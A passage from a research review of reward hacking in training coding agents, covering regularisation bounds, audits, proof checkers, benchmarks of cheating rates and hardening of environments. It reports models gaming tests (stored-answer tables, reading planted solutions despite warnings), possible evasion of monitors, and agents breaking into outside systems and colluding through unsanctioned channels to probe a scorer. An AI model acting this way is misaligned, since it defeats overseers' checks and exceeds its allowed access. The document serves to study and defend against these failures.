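| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

The limit prevented reward hacking in every setting. In traffic and insulin dosing, the policy also achieved more than four fifths of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in pandemic control it achieved about a ninth. The researchers used the limit strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer without the true reward cannot do. For chatbots, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and did not train on it because they found that a policy optimised enough against it could hack it too.

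Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the problem into a contest. An imagined adversary picks the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy, and the policy maximises its reward in that worst case. They solve the adversary's choice exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

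For r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the two bounds guarantee:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.42 | −0.41 |

The newer bound gives a stronger guarantee when the policy changes little, but it stops giving any guarantee at the same divergence as the older bound, so it doesn't help with a policy that turns a rare behaviour into a common one. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method and competitive true rewards, both in simulators and on chatbot answers. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when that assumption held and did worse when the true reward included features absent from training.

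Both guarantees require a value for r, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each setting and ended up with values from 0.3 to 0.9. Both guarantees also require the new policy to stay within behaviour that the base policy sometimes produces, because the true reward could be arbitrarily bad outside it. Some trained policies did go outside it, and the researchers left those trajectories out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. The guarantees would also not cover a coding agent that discovers an entirely new exploit.

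Lu and colleagues report that the χ² limit made the policy worse at coding when the team behind the CATCH testbed applied it. A plausible reason is that the limit penalizes rare correct solutions, and learning to solve hard problems consists largely of making such solutions common.

Lu and colleagues tested a KL penalty, which delayed the sharp rise in hacking from step 72 to step 83. In the last ten steps, hacks made up 67% of attempts, about the same as without any defence. On held-out tasks, the penalised policy cheated in 79% of attempts, up from none of 960 for the starting policy. Its honest success rate was 8.4%, slightly below the starting policy's. A stronger penalty might have prevented more hacking, but it would also have left the policy less room to learn.

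### What a faulty verifier cannot reveal

Methods that keep a policy close to its starting point use no new information about which solutions are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that this limits all such methods. Their proof extends the result described earlier, that one cannot tell from a training record which accepted solutions are wrong.

Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of solution, A and B, but only one of them is correct and the other is a cheat. Because the verifier accepts both, training produces the same record whichever one is the cheat, and the developer cannot use that record to tell them apart. A method that makes B rarer helps if B is the cheat, but otherwise it makes correct solutions rarer. No method that relies on the record alone can therefore guarantee fewer cheats without losing correct solutions, even if the developer knows that some accepted solutions are cheats.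 This limit also applies to penalties for moving away from the base policy. Such a penalty may still work well in a particular case, but only because of some fact about correctness that did not come from the verifier.

The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct solution and that its errors stay fixed. Under those assumptions, it applies to most tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such tests one-sided because a failure is evidence that the solution is wrong, while a pass means only that the test found none of the faults it checks for.

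Moya and colleagues also work out when cheating grows. Cheats affect the update in proportion to their share of accepted solutions. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when cheats started at 10% of accepted solutions. When cheats started at 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and when they started at 50%, it fell from the start. The outcome also depends on whether learning to be correct makes cheating more likely, as it might when both rely on the same skill.

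An audit supplies the missing information by revealing whether an accepted solution is correct. The researchers use audits to correct each update. First they compute the direction that makes the audited cheats less likely. Then they remove any part of that direction that would change how fast the overall pass rate grows. Since every accepted solution is either correct or a cheat, any probability the corrected step takes from cheats goes to correct solutions.

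The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the verifier but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

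The theorem behind this result guarantees fewer cheats and more correct solutions at a given moment if the audits cover every kind of cheat the policy produces and the correction has a stronger effect than the verifier's reward. The experiment shows that partial audits can be enough when there is only one simple cheat. Other work suggests that audits sometimes need to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiments with planted triggers, replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed rather than stalled. To prevent collapse, they had to use a correct verifier at every second step, and even then the policy kept using the trigger.

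Repairing an environment also adds outside information. For example, the expected answer for a new boundary test comes from the reference solution. The theorem is therefore not an argument against hardening.

### Proof checkers and misstated goals

A formal proof checker comes closest to a verifier that cannot be exploited. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small core program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. If the kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs of the given statement, then no amount of optimisation will let a policy pass with an invalid proof.

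For some programs, this would close the specification gap. In the gcd task, a formal statement could require the program to return the correct maximum for every whole number a above 1. The policy's shortcut fails at a = 15, so no proof of that statement would exist.

But the guarantee covers only the statement as written. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a policy could prove that. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A statement can also be vacuous. For example, any claim about every number that is both above 5 and below 3 is true, because there are no such numbers.

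These mistakes are common even in benchmarks that specialists use to measure progress. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings and proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, and some of the software around the kernel had loopholes, both of which inflate scores. Other statements were impossible to prove, so correct work could never pass. Even with a sound kernel, isolation and auditing are therefore still necessary, although they have less to protect.

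Other verifiers that look exact give weaker guarantees. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asked models to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but its checker tested only whether the rule produced the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter verifier built to close this loophole kept the reward in line with true performance. An earlier survey argued that rewards of this kind effectively eliminate reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, but that argument leaves out cases like this one, where the checker works correctly but tests too little.

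Answer checkers for mathematics have the opposite fault of rejecting correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes such a checker as an ordinary program that extracts part of the answer, normalizes it and compares it with the reference, and notes that each step can go wrong. It tests checkers by rewriting the reference answer in a mathematically identical form, so that any rejection is a mistake and nobody has to judge it. According to the survey, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. One sequence of checks also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

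The hard part of using proofs as rewards is translating an informal task into a formal statement. One system in the survey takes the answer that most of a policy's attempts agree on, has a model translate it into Lean, and gives the reward only if a proof succeeds. Training with this reward did about as well as training with the true answers, averaged over nine benchmarks (35.40 against 35.56 for one model). The system's precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six accepted answers was wrong. If Lean's kernel is sound, these errors must come from elsewhere, such as the model's translation, which a policy could learn to exploit.

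Mathematics problems with short answers are relatively easy to translate this way. Bug fixes in ordinary software projects are harder, because a bug report rarely says everything the program should do, and proving a fix correct would require a complete specification. Somebody would have to settle, for every possible input, the same unstated details that make hidden tests unfair.

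## Whether hardening keeps pace with stronger models and longer tasks

Formal proofs and learned graders cannot yet replace tests for ordinary software work, so laboratories will have to keep hardening environments that rely on tests. Critics see hardening as a limited workaround, because developers have to find each flaw before the policy does, even as the policy gets stronger and its tasks get longer.

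### A rare exploit under search pressure

Suppose an exploit works in every environment of a training set, and the policy tries it once in 1,000 attempts. A tester that behaves like the policy and makes three attempts will find it with probability 1 − 0.999³, or 0.3%. Training makes far more attempts. Each step of the Tencent experiment had 256, so the chance of hitting the exploit would be 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or 23%, in any one step and 92% within ten steps. Over all 40,960 attempts in the run, the policy would hit the exploit about 41 times, even if training never made it more common.

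Training would make cheating more common, though, because when a cheat is the only attempt in a group of 16 to pass, it gets an advantage of +3.87.

The policy has a smaller advantage over the tester when a hole exists in only one environment. Each task in the Tencent run received about 160 attempts, which gives the policy a 15% chance of finding such a hole. Reflection's much larger run averaged a little over 100 attempts per task, for a chance of about 10%. Both are far above the tester's 0.3%, but a trick that works on one task in a million teaches the policy little. Flaws that many environments share are more urgent, and a single repair does the most good there.

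However, a tester doesn't have to behave like the policy. A laboratory can instruct it to cheat and let it read the verifier's source code, and it may then quickly find an exploit that the policy finds only once in 1,000 attempts. If the tester tries the exploit in 10% of its attempts, it has a 27% chance of finding it within three attempts and a 96% chance within 30.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, attackers told to cheat on the hardened Terminal Bench tasks succeeded five to six times as often with the source code as without it. Without it, they succeeded in 7.8% of attempts (GPT-5.6 Sol), 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 12.1% (Claude Opus 5). A list of old exploits helped much less. After the researchers moved the verifier into its own container, Sol succeeded in 19.9% of attempts when it had to think of its own attacks, but in only 3.9% when it was given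 documented exploits as hints.

This reply works only for exploits that the tester can think of, and the policy finds others by chance. Xiaomi's final training run contained hacks even though its attacking agent had found none beforehand. Opus 5, when given the source, still beat the hardened Terminal Bench verifiers in 63.1% of attempts.

A laboratory can narrow the gap by testing the current policy throughout the run. Suppose it sets aside 1% of the 40,960 attempts, about 410, and instructs the policy to cheat in them without training on the results. If the instruction raises the exploit's frequency from 0.1% to 5%, these attempts will find it about 20 times, half as often as the ordinary attempts will. They would also already be labeled as attempts to cheat. The value of this testing depends on how much the instruction raises the frequency of exploits that a policy would otherwise hit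 only by accident, which nobody has measured.

### Longer programs leave more behaviour untested

Hardening also has to work on tasks that take an agent hours and produce tens of thousands of lines of code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test results can be trusted as programs grow. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole system, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

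Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks one feature at a time. The second set is hidden and combines the same features without adding any requirement. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test does all of these in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

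Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Most of the variation in the gap comes from factors other than size (R² = 0.21).

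The design of the benchmark may explain part of the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, so a visible test has to cover nearly nine times as much code in a long task. A laboratory that wrote more tests for larger programs might see a smaller gap, but it would need many more tests to cover combinations of features, since twenty features can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

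Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on a task that asked for a C compiler, and hardly changed on several others. The researchers suggest that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the signal, and that they can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

More search did not reliably help either. The researchers ran the agents inside programs that repeatedly ask for improvements and select among the results. The gap between visible and hidden test scores never disappeared as the number of steps grew, and in several settings it widened. In one run on the compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed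 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it had the higher visible score. A training update based on the same visible tests would also favor the table.

Deliberate exploits like that one were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each feature had its own code and the pieces shared no information. The reward in such cases is as wrong as it is for a deliberate exploit, though calling them reward hacking stretches the term, as it does for the faulty gcd program.

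*SpecBench* also contains evidence against a ceiling. Stronger models had smaller gaps because they did better on the hidden tests, although strength was measured with MMLU, a general knowledge test that is only a rough guide to programming ability. The gaps were still large for strong models. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search programs. Developers also give models longer tasks as they improve, which widens the gap, and the study doesn't show which effect will be larger.

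*SpecBench* used its hidden tests only to measure the agents, not to reward them. In training, a laboratory could use such tests as the reward, and the table of stored answers would then earn no reward. The result is therefore a strong argument against rewarding visible tests alone, but a weaker one against hardening in general. A hidden suite is still finite, however, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct.

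### Whether stronger agents cheat more

A stronger model can find more holes, but it may be more or less inclined to use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* measures this inclination by making a hole very easy to find. It adds a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of Terminal Bench's 89 tasks, and a monitor that records every access to those files. The researchers ran five models on every task with five versions of the prompt, for 2,225 runs in all.

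With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of the tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. The researchers then added a general warning that the environment might contain a vulnerability, which the agent should avoid. This is the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew the exact vulnerability would fix it. Sol's rate fell to 15.9% and GLM's to 25.0%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt told the models not to read the folder, Sol never did, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks. In one run with that prompt, GLM had already run the scripts in the folder and reasoned that only reading them was forbidden.

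The researchers call these rates a lower bound, because the monitor misses every hack that avoids the planted files. The rates may also include some innocent behaviour. The note in the folder describes its contents but doesn't forbid reading them, so an agent with no other warning could reasonably open a file while exploring. In one such run, Opus 5 used the tests, told the user it had, and offered to redo the work without them. The rates under the general warning are therefore better evidence of cheating.

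Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, as in Thaman's benchmark. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so the files were often not a last resort.

General ability did not predict the results. The researchers also ran Sol, Opus 5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on two other benchmarks, *ImpossibleBench* and EvilGenie. Each model cheated on 78% to 100% of the contradictory tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM cheated the most of the four on the planted files and the least on *ImpossibleBench*. A model's tendency to cheat seems to depend heavily on the kind of opportunity, so a laboratory that tests for only one kind could easily misjudge the model.

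In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) studied successive models on existing benchmarks, auditing 3,810 passing attempts on five of them. One language model judged each attempt, a second challenged the verdict, and another settled disagreements. A pass counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly bypassed the task in a way relevant to the score. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all of those.

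The clearest changes were on the original version of SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24.5% | Fable 5: 73.5% | Fable 5.1: 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 1.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The results up to the middle column seem to strongly support the sceptics. The stronger models also found new opportunities to cheat. Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and Sol had passed, there were 70 where only Sol cheated and one where only GPT-5.1 did.

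The last column shows that part of the drop comes from how the rates are calculated. They count only tasks that a model passes, so a task drops out if the model stops cheating on it and then fails. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. But when Luo and colleagues compared the models on only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's cheating rate was still 66.7%.

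Most of the drop was in one class of exploit, copying the published fix from the project's history. Across the five benchmarks, such cases fell from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with Sol to 1 with Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment. They analyzed existing runs, and the models may not have had the same access to the history or the network. The newer models may be less inclined to cheat, or someone may have blocked the exploit before they were run.

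Another possibility is that newer models hide their cheating better. METR (2026) raised this worry after evaluating Sol in June. It noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, which was reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR wrote, it could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. This worry applies less to copied fixes than to most other misbehaviour, because an agent has to run commands to get a fix, and those commands appear in the log even if they never appear in its reasoning.

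The same evaluation shows that cheating can affect measurements of a model's strength. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored its cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
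|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheats as failures may understate what the model could do honestly, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

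To decide whether a tester is strong enough to check an environment reliably, engineers need to know how capable both the tester and the policy are. But they measure capability in environments that may themselves have exploitable flaws.

### Why replaying an exploit is not enough

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks and let agents try them again. Their case studies show how a patch can seem to work and still leave the answer accessible to the agent.

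In the first task, agents had copied the fix from the project's history. The task's settings also mentioned the fix in a field that the evaluation software never used, so editing only that field would have had no effect. To prevent the copying, engineers had to change the environment that the agent ran in.

In the second task, agents had to reconstruct a description of a robot. Three models had found a published description, each from a different source. Blocking those three addresses would have left any others open, so the researchers cut off all outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and the only success was one attempt by Fable 5, so the task was still solvable but much harder.

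In the third task, a patch removed a withheld test from the project's history, and replaying the recorded exploit confirmed that it no longer worked. But a readable copy of the test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed that copy, a further run with two models produced one honest pass, and no attempt reached the protected material.

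Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish closing one route to the information from blocking all access to it. A replay can confirm that a route is closed, but confirming that the information is inaccessible requires new attempts by agents that are free to look for other routes. Even then, the claim holds only for those agents and that number of attempts. The last run allowed four attempts, and the paper leaves unclear whether that was four in total or four per model. If agents take a route in one attempt out of seven on average, even eight attempts would miss it 29% of the time.

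### When agents look for the grader outside the environment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

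Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack was to trick the scorer or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and shared infrastructure. The agents could already get the answers without solving the tasks, but a paper about the evaluation had led them to believe, mistakenly, that the scorer would reject answers clearly obtained by cheating.

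This matters for hidden scoring, which most of the hardening measures in the earlier sections rely on to some extent. Hiding the grader makes cheating harder inside the environment, but an agent that thinks its score depends on a rule it can't see has a reason to look for that rule wherever it might be. A capable agent may treat every system it can reach as part of the task, including systems outside the container, which the builders consider the environment's boundary.

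One alternative is to tell agents how the grading works and keep only the test inputs and answers secret. Cryptographers similarly design systems on the assumption that an attacker knows everything except the key. In this case, an accurate description of the grader would have removed the agents' main reason for studying it, although they could then have submitted their cheats with confidence. Disclosure only makes sense if the grader can withstand an attacker who understands it. Attackers with access to the source code succeed often enough to suggest that few current verifiers can.

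A less risky lesson from the incident is that laboratories have a further reason to remove unsolvable tasks from training, as they already try to do. SC Magazine UK reports that a large part of the agents' joint effort went into passing challenges that they considered impossible. An agent with no honest way to succeed may put its whole budget into finding a dishonest one.

The incident took place in an evaluation of agents' ability to break into software, and most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that Greenblatt and his fellow investigators call highly persistent. Ordinary coding environments give agents less practice at breaking into software and less encouragement to do it. But Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been communicating through unsanctioned channels during training since May. Search pressure becomes a much bigger problem if attempts can share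 what they learn, because an exploit that one attempt in 1,000 discovers could then be available to the other 999.

### What helps defenders keep up

The sceptics' case is much weaker now that people no longer have to do all the repairs. Automated attack and repair costs a few dollars per environment, and Zhong and colleagues want it to become a continuous part of maintaining a benchmark, so that nobody has to wait for an exploit to appear in use. The October study also suggests repeating the loop during training as the policy improves. The tester can then improve at the same pace as the policy, and defenders can use each new model that is better at finding holes.

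A model can be a good tester without being strong in every way. On SETA's hardened tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer honestly than Sol did but hacked more, succeeding at least once without the source on 41.9%, compared with 31.0% for Sol. A laboratory could therefore benefit from using several different attackers, including some that are weaker overall than its policy.

Defenders also benefit because exploits repeat. Luo and colleagues found that most violations involved a few recurring weaknesses, especially access to reference solutions. When they audited newer models, most new cases fitted their existing categories, and the categories they added did not require a new method of judging. If this continues, general repairs will stay useful for some time. Luo and colleagues also cite a report by DeepSeek, whose agents looked for answers through unintended routes in production training. The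 company responded by adding controls on files and connections and setting network rules for each task, and its engineers stressed that hardening has to continue as models change.

A stronger tester helps only if the laboratory uses it before the policy has trained on the flawed environment, and the policy always gets more attempts than the tester. Anthropic, which has better information than most about both testers and policies, expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

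Perhaps defenders can accept some exploitable environments, provided that cheating earns less on average than honest work. Suppose cheats work in 10% of environments, the policy can't tell which, and a failed cheat earns zero. Cheating then earns an average of 0.10 per attempt, which is less than honest work earns on a task the policy solves half the time, but more than it earns on a task the policy solves 6% of the time. If the laboratory can recognise failed cheats and give them −1, cheating earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and honest work is better even on the hardest tasks.

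This argument depends on the policy being unable to recognise the vulnerable 10%, but training rewards it for learning to recognise it. The prospect of detection can also lead to evasion. The agents in the Hugging Face case expected the scorer to penalise cheating, so they tried to defeat the scorer.

### Paying models to report holes

Another idea, from a February 2026 post that links to *Inoculation prompting*, is to reward a model for reporting that a task is hackable, so that its search for exploits helps the defenders. A confirmed report would earn slightly more than a pass, for example 1.1 instead of 1. Engineers would then repair or withdraw the environment.

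The proposal requires a demonstration to keep the model from reporting every task it finds difficult. The model would submit two almost identical answers that both clearly fail the task, one with the exploit and one without. If only the answer with the exploit passes, the flaw is real. Other models would check the report, and a human security expert would confirm it. The laboratory could also mix in environments it believes are secure, to catch false reports, and some with known flaws, to catch models that exploit a flaw instead of reporting it.

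The bonus alone would do little to discourage cheating, and most of the benefit would come from acting on the report quickly. If one of eight attempts at a hard task reports the hole for a reward of 1.1, one exploits it for a reward of 1, and six fail honestly, the GRPO formula gives the report an advantage of +1.84, the cheat +1.62 and each failure −0.58. Training then encourages the cheat almost as much as the report. If the laboratory uses the confirmed report to cancel the cheat's reward before the update, the report gets +2.65 and the cheat −0.38.

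Nobody has tested the scheme in training. The results in *ImpossibleBench* are somewhat encouraging because OpenAI's models cheated much less when they could report a faulty task, even without a reward for reporting it. But a policy that earns more reward from finding holes than from solving hard problems will get very good at finding holes. That skill could be misused later, a risk acknowledged in the proposal.

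### How researchers divide

Few researchers argue that laboratories should stop hardening their environments, but researchers disagree about how much else is needed. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a forum post from 2025, puts robust environments first and divides the work into improving the reward, limiting what the model can do, and removing bad tasks. It recommends evaluating reward hacking in ways that take fewer resources so that developers can find fixes that generalise, and it suggests concentrating the effort at the end of training.

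The list also describes a way to avoid hardening every environment. A laboratory could train one model on many cheap, flawed environments, then teach a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the trained model's honest work on a smaller set of robust environments. Imitation needs far fewer examples than reinforcement learning, so the laboratory could check each one carefully. The new model would have had little or no training that rewarded cheating. However, according to the list, some of the first model's tendencies might pass to the second even through clean examples, particularly when both start from the same base.

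Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes shaping what a model learns when it is rewarded for a hack. Developers would try to make the model most likely to learn a harmless desire for reward, rather than something worse such as a desire for long-term power. They might then be able to satisfy the desire for reward when the model is in use, which would remove its reason to cheat. The proposal is compatible with hardening but assumes that hardening will sometimes fail.

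*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* notes that companies have commercial reasons to solve some reward hacking problems, but *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that less scrupulous researchers at these companies might settle for quick fixes without good long-term safety properties. Both can be right, because commercial incentives depend on what customers notice. A company loses customers when its model fakes passing tests, so it will pay to stop that. It has less reason to pay for finding a habit that appears only when the model predicts it can fool a grader, because few customers will see it.

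Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from trivial to difficult for the best open coding models. Its researchers want to learn, among other things, how much it helps to remove only the easy ones. If policies mostly learn to cheat from easy exploits, ordinary hardening could prevent the habit from forming even while harder exploits remain. The Tencent result is some evidence for this, because hacking did not spread although a quarter of the environments stayed exploitable. However, a stronger policy in a longer run might learn to cheat from the difficult exploits alone.
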